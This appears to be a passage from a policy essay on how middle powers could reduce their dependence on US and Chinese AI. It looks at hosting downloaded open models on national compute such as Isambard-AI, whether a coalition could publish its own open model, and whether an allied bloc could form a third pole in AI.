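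Running a stored model domestically can take many chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, a single copy fills the memory of 30 chips in Britain's Isambard-AI, not counting the memory it needs to run. Isambard-AI could hold about 180 copies if it did nothing else. Each copy can answer many people at once, so this would probably cover a good part of the government's needs, but not those of a whole economy. A country's existing chips will keep working for years after an export ban, so this hedge protects well against a sudden cut-off but poorly against a long one.

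A coalition of middle powers could stop depending on Chinese releases by publishing its own open model, a few months behind the frontier. Leicht doubts that the US government would tolerate this. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he notes that terrorists and hostile states could also download such a model, and that American companies would have only about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

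### A third pole or better terms

China showed that it was a pole in 2025, when a shortage of rare earths led Washington to relax some of its own controls. No middle power has used AI to win a similar concession. The Netherlands controls the most valuable chokepoint but has mostly used it as Washington asked. The EU can impose conditions on AI companies but cannot ensure that they supply it with models, and the two leaders could do without any model from Mistral or the Korean teams.

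An allied bloc is the only plausible candidate for a third pole. The countries that could pay for a $500 billion project also make the lithography machines and much of the advanced memory that American companies need. They would become a pole if they used these products to bargain as one state and Washington believed they would carry out a threat. Their governments have instead joined American agreements one by one, and the Montréal summit showed that even Canada and the EU have trouble agreeing on how close they want to be.

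Countries with national programmes still depend on foreign AI, but on better terms, and some of the improvements are useful. A ministry that only rents an American model can lose access in an afternoon, as happened in June 2026, while one with its own chips and a downloaded model can keep working as it looks for another supplier. This protection costs perhaps a thousandth as much as an allied frontier project, so governments that doubt the project will ever happen have good reason to buy the protection first.
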